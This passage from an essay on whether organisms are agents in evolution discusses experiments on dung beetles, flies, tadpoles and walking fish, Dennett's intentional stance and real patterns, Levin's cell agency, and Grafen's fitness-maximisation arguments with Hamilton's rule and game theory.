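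Losing the dung they had worked on had no detectable effect on the larvae's survival or speed of development. But *O. gazella* females that had kept their dung as larvae made more and larger brood balls for their own young. Males and females normally differ in the length of their front legs, which they use for digging. Among beetles that had kept losing their dung as larvae, this difference disappeared in two species and shrank in *O. gazella*.

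The larvae's activity therefore affects their growth and, in at least one species, their reproduction, but this does not show that it changes selection. If reworked dung helped every larva equally, selection would still favour the same traits as strongly as before. To detect a change, researchers would have to compare selection gradients in reworked and fresh dung, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selection on individual traits.

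It is also unclear why reworking helps. Schwab and colleagues suggest that the larva turns the ball into something like a cow's rumen, in which microbes break down tough plant matter before the larva eats it again. In laboratory tests, microbes from occupied balls made significant use of ten of the carbon compounds tested, compared with only two for microbes from empty balls. Later experiments in *Vertically inherited microbiota and environment-modifying behaviors indirectly shape the exaggeration* (Rohner and Moczek, 2023) fit this explanation. Beetles were generally smaller when the larvae could not rework their dung or did not inherit their mother's microbes.

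If the explanation is right, a newly hatched larva should do well in dung that another larva has reworked. McConnell and Rohner (2025), in *Environmental modifications of dung beetle larvae shape their growth and life history*, tested this with 217 eggs of *O. gazella*, which they classify in a different genus. They placed each egg in fresh dung, in dung that had stood for eight days without a larva, or in dung that a larva of the same or another species had reworked for eight days. Larvae in dung reworked by their own species took nearly five days longer to become adults than larvae in fresh dung. After a week they also weighed less than larvae in dung that the other species had reworked.

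This result counts against the rumen explanation but not against the earlier finding that larvae benefit from keeping their own dung. The second larva ate what the first had left, although McConnell and Rohner saw no obvious shortage. They had also washed the eggs to remove the mother's microbes, and reworking the dung may help only when those microbes are present. Larvae in dung that had stood empty developed just as slowly, so the age of the dung may explain most of the delay. Fungi sometimes grew in the empty balls but not in the occupied ones, and McConnell and Rohner now suspect that larvae benefit by suppressing harmful microbes.

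Schwab and colleagues based the original experiment on niche construction theory rather than the idea of agency, although Moczek helped to develop the agential perspective. They describe niche construction theory as "fully congruent" with older ideas such as the extended phenotype. McConnell and Rohner expected dung to suit the species that had reworked it because they were testing whether reworking is an adaptation. Neither experiment depends on whether a larva is trying to improve its food. Researchers might look for a goal by giving larvae dung that is already finely ground and seeing whether they chew it less.

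### Heat-shocked flies

Other experiments test whether a change that the environment causes in an organism can become hereditary. For *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) heated fruit fly pupae to 40°C for four hours. About a third of them became adults missing part or all of a small vein across the wing. Without the heat shock, no flies of this strain lacked the vein.

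Waddington bred one line only from heated flies that had lost the vein and another only from heated flies that had kept it. By the 23rd generation, 97 per cent of heated flies in the first line lost the vein, compared with 14 per cent in the second. He also left some pupae of the first line unheated in each generation, and from generation 14 onwards a few of these flies lacked the vein. By breeding from them, he produced strains in which 67 to 95 per cent of flies lacked the vein at an ordinary 25°C. Waddington called this process genetic assimilation.

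This looks like the inheritance of an acquired characteristic, but ordinary selection can produce it. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how.

1. Many gene variants each make a fly slightly more likely to lose the vein, and a fly with ten or more of them loses it.
2. No fly in the original strain has more than eight, so they all have normal wings.
3. A heat shock has the same effect as three extra variants. Flies with seven or eight now lose the vein, and the experimenter breeds from them.
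4. Their offspring inherit different combinations of these variants. After several generations, some have ten or more and lose the vein without any heat.

Waddington's results fit this account. The flies responded to selection immediately, which suggests that the variants were already present. Crosses between strains showed that many genes were involved. He saw no need to suppose that the heat had caused new mutations. The genetics website Genes to Genomes reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated the procedure with DNA sequencing and found that new mutations can also produce the effect.

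*The agency of organisms* describes Waddington as seeing organisms as active agents in their own evolution. In this experiment, however, the flies had no influence over selection, because Waddington decided which of them would breed. He chose the missing vein arbitrarily and had no reason to think that it helped flies survive heat. He wanted to test a theory about how selection stabilises development. The experiment established that a trait can appear before the genes that make it reliable, as Laland and colleagues say often happens. It did not show how often this happens in nature, and it is not evidence for or against the view that organisms are agents.

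### Tadpoles that turn carnivorous

Wray and Hoekstra objected that there were few examples of genetic assimilation outside the laboratory. North American spadefoot toads may provide one. Tadpoles of the genus *Spea* usually eat algae and debris, but if they eat shrimp or other tadpoles, some develop into a distinctive carnivorous form. In *Spea bombifrons*, nearly all tadpoles from certain areas become carnivores whatever they eat.

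According to the plasticity-first hypothesis, a new form such as the carnivorous tadpole of *Spea* begins when a new environment alters how animals develop. Some genotypes respond better than others, and selection then refines the response. Nobody can rear the ancestors of *Spea*, so biologists substituted a related toad that never produces carnivores, *Scaphiopus holbrookii*. They raised 60 of its tadpoles on debris and 60 on shrimp. They also raised about 150 tadpoles on each diet from *Spea multiplicata*, which can produce carnivores.

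| Trait | Carnivorous form | *Scaphiopus* fed shrimp | *Spea multiplicata* fed shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gut | Short | Shorter | Shorter |
| Rows of tooth-like denticles | Few | Fewer | Fewer |
| Mouthparts | Notched | Less notched | More notched |
| Jaw muscles | Large | No clear change | Larger |

*Scaphiopus* tadpoles grew worse on shrimp than on debris, while *Spea multiplicata* grew equally well on both. Diet also affected the activity of five of the eight genes the biologists measured in *Scaphiopus*, but only one changed in the direction expected to help. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if the ancestor responded poorly to shrimp and selection later improved the response.

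The case has weaknesses. *Scaphiopus* has been evolving for as long as *Spea* has, so it may not respond as their common ancestor did. All the *Scaphiopus* tadpoles in the experiment came from two pairs of parents. Many vertebrates develop shorter guts when they eat meat, so that similarity is weak evidence. *Spea* carnivores also have a spike on the palate that *Scaphiopus* does not seem to develop on any diet, and a later mutation may have produced it. Isdaner and colleagues (2023) conclude that ancestral responses to stress might "jump-start" evolutionary innovation, but that turning them into more complex responses might take substantial further change in each lineage.

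Tadpoles that started eating shrimp could have changed the selection they faced, because genetic differences that had not mattered before would now affect their growth. The experiment does not measure that effect, because the biologists chose the diets. Its results count against the assumption that new forms can begin only with new mutations. But they fit a version of standard theory in which selection acts on norms of reaction, and the biologists did not need the concept of agency to obtain them.

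The tadpoles create a difficulty for the agential perspective, because Walsh's account relies on developing organisms adjusting to new conditions in ways that serve their goals. *Scaphiopus* tadpoles shortened their guts, which should help them digest shrimp, but their mouthparts became worse at catching shrimp. Agents can fail, but if selection had to correct these failures, then selection explains much of how well the parts of the carnivorous form now work together.

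### Fish that learn to walk

Defenders of agency have a more promising case in *Polypterus*, the African fish that Jerry Coyne discussed. It has lungs and can walk clumsily on its front fins, though it spends most of its life in water. Standen, Du and Larsson (2014), in *Developmental plasticity and the origin of tetrapods*, raised one group on land and another in water. Grant (2014), in *Walking Fish Model Evolution*, reports that the land group had 111 fish, which were two months old at the start. The experiment lasted eight months.

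When both groups walked, the fish raised on land took quicker steps, planted their fins closer to the middle of the body, held their heads higher and had fins that slipped less. Their collarbones were narrower, with projections about 11 per cent longer, and other changes in the shoulder gave the fins more room to move. Standen and colleagues note that similar changes appear in fossils from about 400 million years ago, when fish were giving rise to four-limbed animals. They timed the steps of only 12 fish raised on land and 6 raised in water, and compared the bones of 15 raised on land and 7 raised in water.

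The resemblance to the fossils is suggestive, but the experiment covered a single generation. Standen and colleagues write that finding out how such responses affect evolution would take many generations. Hutchinson (2014), in *Dynasty of the Plastic Fish*, adds that nobody knows whether the fish's capacity to respond is heritable enough for selection to act on it. *Polypterus* also never gave rise to land animals. Nor does the experiment provide evidence that the fish's activity changed selection. Ancient fish that ventured ashore would have exposed themselves to new selection, but researchers put these fish on land.

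The better walking and the altered bones may have different explanations. Standen and colleagues suggest that the fish improved their gait through practice, and it is natural to describe practising fish as trying to get somewhere. They attribute the altered bones to the new forces on the skeleton, which would act on a fish whether or not it had a goal. *Walking elicits muscle functional changes in the pectoral fin of Polypterus senegalus* (2025) examines how fish that live in water use their fin muscles when swimming and walking. Life on land changes the type of muscle fibre in the fins, but the exact mechanism is unknown.

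Researchers could try to separate the effects of weight and effort by keeping some fish on land but preventing them from walking. If these fish developed the same bones as the walkers, trying to walk would have made no difference to the skeleton. If only the walkers' bones changed, effort would matter, though critics could still attribute the change to the forces walking puts on bone.

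## The intentional stance: useful description or real property

Someone watching *Polypterus* practise on land might say that the fish is trying to walk. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that such a description can be both useful and true, even if no part of the animal corresponds to the word "trying". If he was right, the organism-as-agent heuristic is closer than it looks to the thesis that organisms are agents, because being an agent might mostly consist of behaving in ways that make the heuristic work.

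### Three stances towards a rat

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, or what natural selection shaped it to do, without asking how its parts do this. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs and desires. Each stance gives quicker predictions than the one before, but there are more ways to be wrong. A design prediction fails if the thing is broken, and an intentional prediction also fails if the thing is less rational than assumed.

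Nobody could follow a mother rat's molecules and predict that she would kill a malformed pup. From the design stance, one could say that rats have a mechanism for killing pups with certain defects. From the intentional stance, one could say that she knows the pup will not survive and does not want to waste resources on it. Biologists who talk this way are usually explaining why the behaviour evolved. Mothers that stopped feeding doomed pups had more resources for the healthy ones, whether or not they knew or wanted anything.

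Dennett called reasons like this free-floating rationales. There is a good reason for the rat to kill the pup, and rats behave this way because of it, even if no rat has ever thought of it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares such rules to the principles of aerodynamics, which birds' wings conform to although nothing in the bird represents them.

Another of Dennett's examples involves an adult bird, its chicks and a predator. An essay republished by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Dan Dennett on Patterns (and Ontology)* objects that the rationale for the bird's behaviour makes nothing more predictable, because it only restates how the bird, the chicks and the predator are related. This is true for someone who already knows how selection acted, but a biologist who doesn't know can use such a rationale to form a hypothesis, for instance that mother rats will spare pups whose defects do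 not threaten their survival. Okasha thinks Dennett was perhaps too optimistic about how often this helps.

A reason can also belong to the animal itself. When a predator approaches their young, piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing and lead it away. According to Okasha, the ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the plover wants to draw the intruder off, because only this would explain how precisely its display follows the intruder's movements. If she is right, the plover acts on the reason. Otherwise the reason is free-floating, meaning that it explains why the display evolved but is not the plover's own. Free-floating rationales therefore support the heuristic without showing that any particular animal is an agent.

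### Stripes and noise

Dennett begins his defence of a middle position with six frames of printed dots, each with ten rows of ninety. He made them using a program that printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to form five black bars. The program also added random errors to each frame, affecting 1 per cent of the dots in the cleanest frame and 50 per cent in the worst.

One way to send somebody a frame is to list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Another is to describe the stripes and then list the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If a proportion p of the dots have the wrong colour, information theory gives the approximate number of bits needed for the exceptions:

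900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the stripes takes a few more bits. The saving is very large with 1 per cent noise and still nearly a fifth with 25 per cent. With 50 per cent there is no saving, so by Dennett's test the frame contains no stripes, even though the same program printed it. A frame's history therefore does not determine which patterns it contains. Similarly, the chemists' hare, which has no ancestors, would show the same patterns of behaviour as a wild one.

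Giving a frame a short name, such as "F", does not avoid the need for a long description, because, as Dennett points out, a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, a goal shortens the description of an animal's behavior only if it covers many movements. If an observer says that a hare wanted to turn left each time it turns left, the list of wants will be as long as the list of turns.

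Suppose that a hare makes 100 turns, each to the left or the right, and that the rule "turn towards the thicket" correctly predicts 90 of them. Listing the exceptions takes about 47 bits, while listing every turn takes 100, so the rule describes a real pattern. In Lee and McShea's bacteria, only about 52 per cent of moves went up the chemical gradient. Knowing this saves about 39 of the 26,303 bits needed to list the moves, and stating the rule might take more bits than that. Being describable by a goal is therefore a matter of degree, and some organisms barely qualify on some records of their behaviour.

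To support the claim that something is an agent, a description in terms of goals has to do better than the physical and design descriptions. Saving bits compared with a list of everything that happened is not enough, since a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is also highly predictable, and so is a hare's moult once one knows the length of the day.

### A chess player made of squares

Dennett's example of a case where it does better is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off. Every square has eight neighbours, and a single rule determines what happens at each tick of the clock:

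- If exactly three neighbours are on, the square will be on.
- If exactly two are on, the square stays as it is.
- Otherwise, the square will be off.

From the physical stance, one can apply this rule to every square and predict the future perfectly. But some groups of squares behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five squares that regains its shape every four ticks, one step further along a diagonal. It is natural to say that the glider moves, although no square does. Predicting where gliders will go is easier than calculating every square, but less reliable, because stray squares can destroy them.

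Mathematicians have proved that one could build a working computer from gliders and similar shapes. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would take up about ten trillion squares. Such a computer could play chess. Anyone who realised it was playing chess could predict its next state by working out white's best move, instead of calculating the state of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

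Everything in Conway's Game of Life happens by Conway's rule, so the chess player is not an extra force acting on the squares, but Dennett concludes that it is still a real pattern. This supports Philip Ball's argument that agency can be real even though mechanisms produce it. It gives less support to Denis Walsh's view that goals explain something a full description of the mechanism leaves out, because someone who calculated every square would predict every move correctly, even though they would miss a much shorter description.

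Dennett also thinks that such patterns can be causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, because more passers-by will understand it. The sign's meaning to them predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does, and an experimenter can test this by changing the wording. Prediction and experiment together are a reasonable standard for calling something a cause, but the standard is harder to apply to a hare, because an experimenter can change a hare's goal less easily than the wording of a sign.

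### How real is a real pattern?

Instrumentalists hold that goals and beliefs are useful fictions. For them, "The hare wants to reach the thicket" is worth saying if it helps people predict what the hare will do, and there is no further question of whether it is true. At the other extreme, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. On this view, "wants" is literally true only of an animal whose inner states represent what it wants and cause what it does.

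Dennett called his position mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but a crane can fall over if its engineers get the position wrong. He admitted that a useless point can be defined just as exactly, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Centres of gravity deserve to be taken seriously because they help describe real forces.

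A thermostat is a weak case for mild realism. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees" is no shorter than "It turns the heater on below 20 degrees", so the intentional stance has no advantage over the design stance. An instrumentalist would add that the first description does no harm. Someone who requires inner states might be more willing to say that the thermostat wants something, since it has a setting that it compares with the temperature. Fodor would not have said so, because he thought that beliefs are like sentences written in the brain.

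A chess program is a better candidate on every view. The intentional stance makes its moves much easier to predict, and a typical program contains a representation of the board and a way of scoring positions. But suppose the program also tends to bring its queen out early, although no line of its code specifies this. A mild realist can say that it really prefers to do this, while someone who requires inner states will say that the preference exists only in the observer's summary. Even if the mild realist is right, examining the program has a practical use. If the habit is a side effect of how the program scores open lines, it may disappear in positions where those lines are closed, and only someone who has examined the scoring would expect that.

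Some hunting wasps look as if they plan ahead. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a *Sphex* wasp drag a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance, go inside as if to check the burrow, and then come out and pull the cricket in. When he moved the cricket a short distance away while she was inside, she brought it back to the entrance and went inside again. He repeated this about forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in.

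In ordinary conditions, "She wants to make sure the burrow is safe" predicts the wasp's behavior well. Fabre's trick shows that "A cricket at the entrance makes her go inside" predicts it better and is at least as short. An instrumentalist would therefore switch to the design stance, and a mild realist would say that the pattern about the cricket is shorter and more accurate. Someone who requires inner states would conclude that she does not act on a lasting belief that the burrow is clear. But Fabre also found wasps elsewhere that stopped falling for the trick after two or three attempts, so one wasp that keeps falling for it is poor evidence about wasps in general.

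Psychologists have a more systematic way to look for inner goals. Okasha describes two tests that Anthony Dickinson proposed for rats that press a lever to get food. In the first, the experimenter makes the food unappealing to the rat. If the rat keeps pressing as before, the pressing is only a habit, but if it stops, it was pressing because it wanted the food. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, to see whether the rat can learn what now produces it. Dickinson argued that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn such causal connections.

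These tests give the demand for inner states an empirical basis, because they can distinguish between two rats that press the same lever equally often but differ in their inner states. But they leave the mother rat's reason for killing a pup in doubt. Rats can pursue food as a goal, but this is no evidence that she kills the pup because she expects it to die.

Okasha suspects that Dennett was right that there is no sharp line between having goals and merely behaving as if one had them, though there are still clear cases of each. He also points out that if an animal behaved in every possible test as if it had beliefs and desires, no experiment could show that it lacked them. Mild realists can take this as a reason to stop asking whether the animal really has them. Their opponents can reply that real animals rarely behave this way in every test, and that *Portia* spiders seemed to be planning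 until experiments showed that they were following a simple visual rule.

### Treating cells as agents

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how bodies grow and repair themselves, wants to extend the intentional stance to parts of organisms. In *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) argue that biologists' caution about purposes has become a "straitjacket". Biologists will say that antibodies seek their targets, but only as a teaching metaphor. Levin and Dennett compare this caution to behaviourism, the school of psychology that avoided explaining people's actions by their beliefs and hopes. They point out that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed machines since the 1940s. They do not credit cells with understanding, and liken them to "idiot savants" with no insight into their own talents.

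Levin named the programme in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), and Levin and Resnik have since spelled out its standard of proof. They treat every claim that a system has a goal or some intelligence as a hypothesis about how best to interact with it. One can move a clock only by force, but one can train a dog with rewards and persuade a person with reasons. To place a tissue on this scale, researchers should try the tools suited to each level and see which let them predict and control it best. A thermostat counts as an agent, though a very simple one, while a lump of granite does not.

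The programme rests largely on experiments with regeneration. Besides the induced eye and the regrown leg, Levin and Resnik cite newts whose cells are much larger than normal because they contain extra copies of their DNA. These newts still grow to the normal size and shape. Newt cells can form a kidney tubule either by cooperating with their neighbours or by bending their own internal skeletons. This is plasticity in Nagel's sense, since the tissue reaches the same result by different means.

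Levin says in the John Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence without a brain* that people have cut a planarian flatworm into about 275 pieces and each piece regrew whatever was missing. When researchers put planarians in water containing barium, which blocks the normal exchange of potassium, the worms' heads degenerated. The worms then grew new heads that could tolerate barium, changing the activity of only a few of their genes. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely new challenge for planarians.

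This looks like what Jerry Coyne said he had never seen, a system that copes with a change its ancestors could not have met, but barium may cause a kind of damage that planarians' ancestors did meet. Other things can also upset the balance of potassium in a cell, and selection could have favoured a general response to that. To rule this out, researchers would need to know how the worms settle on the right genes. Until then, the experiment shows that the tissue is surprisingly flexible, but not that it has a goal in any sense beyond feedback.

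Levin and Resnik would not regard that as a defeat. They accept that an account of homeostasis may not need to mention agency, and they judge the idea of goals by the experiments it prompts. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, likewise say that the study of cognition should work upwards from simple forms of life rather than start from an armchair definition. This is good advice about research, but researchers still need a definition to decide what would count as finding cognition in a worm.

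### Useful to whom?

How much a description helps with prediction and control depends on who is using it. Treating a tissue as goal-directed may help an engineer who knows control theory but be no use to a chemist who does not. A being that could follow every molecule would not need to treat the tissue that way. If having a goal means being usefully described as having one, it is unclear who must find the description useful.

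Levin and Resnik write that the detection of agency is "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical". That is not a problem if it applies only to detection, since finding a planet also depends on having a good enough telescope. But they also hold that a goal exists whenever tools based on goals work well on the system. Taken literally, this means a tissue could acquire a goal when somebody invents a new technique. They could avoid this by saying that a goal exists if such tools would work, whether or not anybody has them.

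Dennett's test already has this form. A shorter description of the hare's turns exists even if nobody has noticed it, and it still exists for the being that follows every molecule. But Dennett left the choice between patterns to the observer. He imagined two people who interpret the same woman, Ella, in different ways. Each predicts most of what she does and dismisses the failures as noise. They may disagree even about a major decision, and each will sometimes be right where the other is wrong. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs.

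The hare raises the same problem. "Turn away from the fox" might also predict 90 of its 100 turns, though not the same 90. By Dennett's test, both patterns are real. A biologist could move the thicket or take away the fox to see which rule still works, but other rules might fit the new results too, as they did with the thermostat. Users of the heuristic can accept this and choose whichever rule suits their purpose, provided they watch for the details that, as Bourrat and Barron warn, goal-based explanations can omit. Those who hold that the hare literally has a goal need one of the two rules to describe that goal. Mild realism does not guarantee that one does, so they have a reason to look for inner states.

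### Seeing agents that are not there

A more sceptical argument starts from human psychology. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle. Of the 34 people they asked simply to describe it, all but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. Okasha cites later evidence that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. This tendency may have evolved because it helped our ancestors to survive. Perhaps it did so because mistaking a branch for a snake is less dangerous than the opposite mistake.

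If people see agents this readily, their impression that hares and embryos have goals is weak evidence that these organisms have them. This readiness also fits Okasha's suggestion that the processes people call goal-directed may have little in common except the impression they make on us. In that case, we would be projecting goal-directedness onto nature. Biologists and philosophers share this tendency, and they chose most of the examples in this debate because they seemed purposeful.

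This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it cannot show that they are false. People see purposes in one another just as readily, and they are usually right. The ethologist David McFarland concluded that even our own goals are a delusion produced by natural selection, but according to Okasha he seems to have thought so because he did not believe in mental representations at all. The bias may also lead people to overlook minds. Levin and Resnik think people are quick to see minds in things that move about like animals and slow to see them in tissues, whose problems involve shape and chemistry.

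The obvious way to find out whether an impression is a projection is to test predictions based on it. Dennett made this point by comparing the intentional stance with astrology. Astrologers also find elaborate patterns in events, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them. People who bet that someone will duck when a brick flies at them win. By this standard, a hare's goals are much better supported than a person's horoscope. Dickinson's tests apply a similar standard to wants.

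The film shows how an impression of purpose can be partly right. Heider and Simmel made it by moving cut-out shapes a little at a time, and they planned the movements. Viewers were therefore right to see a purpose behind the chase, although it belonged to the film-makers rather than the triangles.

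## Organisms as maximisers of fitness

Anyone who takes the intentional stance towards an animal has to work out what it wants. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen developed a more formal version of the organism-as-agent heuristic that fixes the goal in advance by treating every organism as if it wanted to maximise its fitness. Biologists can then calculate what the organism ought to do and try to prove that natural selection would lead it to do so.

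### From utility to fitness

Economists infer a person's utility from consistent choices, so someone with almost any consistent preference can be described as maximising utility, even if the preference is for something harmful. Grafen's analogy replaces utility with fitness, which biologists can measure without observing choices. The claim that organisms maximise fitness is therefore easier to prove wrong, because an animal might choose consistently and still leave fewer offspring than it could have.

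Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, writes the organism's problem as

maximise f(φ), where φ belongs to Φ

Φ is the feasible set, which contains every phenotype open to the organism within the limits set by its body, its information and the laws of physics. f(φ) is the fitness of phenotype φ. In the simplest case, this is the number of the organism's gametes (eggs or sperm) that end up in offspring. If a cactus could have spines of 1, 2 or 3 centimetres, and these led to 4, 6 and 5 successful gametes, the solution would be 2 centimetres. Selection among the cactus's ancestors does the "choosing", and the cactus itself does not compare the options. The analogy can therefore support the heuristic of treating organisms as agents, but not the thesis that they are agents.

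Grafen wanted to justify the assumption that selection maximises fitness. According to Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, ecology textbooks take this assumption for granted, while most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify it.

### What Grafen proved

Grafen starts from a simple form of the Price equation:

Δp̄ = Cov(p, w/w̄)

Here p is the fraction of an individual's copies of a gene that are a particular variant, and w is the individual's number of successful gametes. A bar marks the population's average, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that two of four hares carry only the variant and leave 3 successful gametes each, while the other two lack it and leave 1 each. The covariance of w/w̄ and p is 0.25, so the variant's frequency should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting the gametes gives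 the same answer, since 6 of the 8 carry the variant.

Grafen then defined two conditions. A population has "scope for selection" if the average of some possible heritable score would change in the next generation, which is true whenever individuals differ in expected fitness. It has "potential for positive selection" if some feasible phenotype would spread if it were present. In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, Grafen (2002) proved four links between these conditions and the organism's problem:

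- If every organism has an optimal phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection.
- If all organisms fall short of the optimum equally, there is potential but no scope.
- If organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and gene variants that go with higher fitness become more common.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has an optimal phenotype.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that parents pass on their gene variants fairly, and that all organisms face the same problem. Lightning may kill one organism and not another, but it must be equally likely to strike each. In the 2002 version, an organism's fitness could not depend on what others did.

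In these results, the same measure of fitness applies to every trait. Grafen concludes that an animal's liver, kidneys, heart and brain should work together as if they had a common goal. If so, biologists have a reason to attribute a goal to the whole animal as well as functions to its parts. But the argument covers only genes with the same pattern of inheritance, and genes with different patterns can come into conflict.

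### Why an organism "tries" to help its relatives

An animal that gives up offspring to help a sibling seems not to maximise its fitness. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how selection could favour such behaviour. Suppose a rare gene variant makes its carrier give up c offspring so that a relative can have b more.

1. Each of the c lost offspring would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant, so the loss is c/2 copies on average.
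2. The relative also carries the variant with probability r, their relatedness. For full siblings, r is 1/2.
3. If the relative carries it, each of the b extra offspring has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. The average gain is therefore rb/2 copies.
4. The variant spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that rb > c.

This condition is called Hamilton's rule. If b is 3 and c is 1, helping a full sibling satisfies it, because rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1. On average, the variant gains 0.75 copies and loses 0.5. For half-siblings r is 0.25, so rb is 0.75, which is less than 1, and the variant declines.

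An animal trying to have as many offspring as possible would help neither its full sibling nor its half-sibling. To predict that it will help only the full sibling, a biologist has to attribute to it the goal of maximising inclusive fitness, which *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* defines as the organism's own fitness plus its effects on the fitness of others, weighted by relatedness. Helping the full sibling raises the animal's inclusive fitness by 0.5, while helping the half-sibling lowers it by 0.25.

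Biologists can also predict the spread of helping by counting all the offspring an individual has, including those it has because others helped. This method usually gives the same prediction as inclusive fitness, but an animal has no control over the help it receives. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects the animal causes, so it makes more sense as the quantity an animal "tries" to maximise. Grafen later extended his four links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised, assuming that the effects of different actions add up.

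This goal also makes sense of the honeybee that dies when she stings, which was a difficulty for the theory of autonomy. Most workers never reproduce, so a worker loses few potential offspring by dying, and her sting may save many relatives.

### When the best phenotype cannot take over

People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant have some protection against malaria, while people with two copies develop sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with one copy have a fitness of 1. Having no copies costs 0.1, and having two costs 0.8. The variant spreads while it is rare, because nearly all its carriers have a single copy, but as it becomes common more people inherit two. Its frequency settles at

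q = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11

and mean fitness at

1 − 0.1 × (0.89)² − 0.8 × (0.11)² ≈ 0.91

Only about a fifth of people are then born with the best phenotype. It can never become universal, because when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit none and a quarter inherit two. If everyone started with one copy, mean fitness would fall from 1 to 0.775 in one generation.

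Birch uses cases like this to argue that Grafen's links do not show that selection leads to optimal organisms. When every organism has one copy of the variant, there is no scope for selection, because all are equally fit, and no potential for it, because none could do better. Yet that population changes at once. The population with the variant at a frequency of 0.11 is stable, but it has both scope and potential for selection. Grafen's two conditions, no scope and no potential, are therefore not equivalent to the stable equilibrium that ecologists need.

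Grafen had drawn attention to such cases himself. He accepts that his results do not show when organisms can be expected to reach the optimum, though he thinks they suggest that populations at equilibrium will often be close to it. Peter Hammerstein offers another defence, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. A mutation that protects people from malaria without causing anaemia might one day arise, and it could then spread to everyone. Birch replies that this depends on whether such a mutation arises before the environment changes, which theory alone cannot establish. Grafen cannot use this defence because his proofs exclude mutation.

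The sickle-cell example also shows why it matters what is supposed to be maximised. In this simple model, 0.91 is the highest mean fitness that a randomly mating population can sustain. The population reaches this maximum even though four-fifths of its members lack the best phenotype. Grafen calls mean fitness a "false trail" because ecologists want to know which phenotype is best for an individual, not which mixture of genes is best for a population. He is right that examples in which mean fitness falls do not refute his analogy. But the sickle-cell case is a problem for the analogy on his own terms, because most individuals lack the best phenotype.

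### When the best choice depends on others

In Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, producing sons is advantageous only while sons are scarce. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it means no phenotype is best in all circumstances. An organism may still be doing the best it can given what the others are doing. If every organism is, the population is at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

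This saves a form of maximisation, but the target may change in every generation. In contests like rock-paper-scissors, each variant beats one rival and loses to another, so variants can replace one another indefinitely without any overall improvement. In the PhilArchive abstract of *Formal Darwinism: Some questions* (2014), Sahotra Sarkar finds it implausible that anything closely related to fitness is maximised under frequency dependence.

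The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a different problem in *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998). He examined what he called the heuristic of personification, which is to predict which trait will evolve by asking which one a rational agent would choose to maximise fitness. His counterexample was the prisoner's dilemma, as when two animals meet and each can give up 1 unit of fitness to give the other 3.

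| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Animal helps | 2 | −1 |
| Animal does not help | 3 | 0 |

An animal gets 1 more by not helping, whatever its partner does. A rational agent who always takes the option that is better whatever happens will therefore not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same puzzle, in which each player does better by looking after itself, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

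Selection can have the opposite result, because it compares the average helper with the average non-helper, and they may have different partners. Suppose that half the population helps and that partners resemble each other as full siblings do. A helper then has a 75 per cent chance of meeting another helper, and a non-helper has a 25 per cent chance. Their average payoffs are

helpers: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−1) = 1.25

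non-helpers: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.75

Helping spreads even though the rational agent rejected it, and it can do so when the partners are not relatives. Skyrms quotes Hamilton's remark that altruists might also end up together because they recognise one another or prefer the same habitat.

Changing the agent's goal can rescue the heuristic. If the partners are full siblings and the agent aims to maximise inclusive fitness, helping is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 more than not helping, whatever the sibling does. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* describes how relatedness can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is the better choice for both players.

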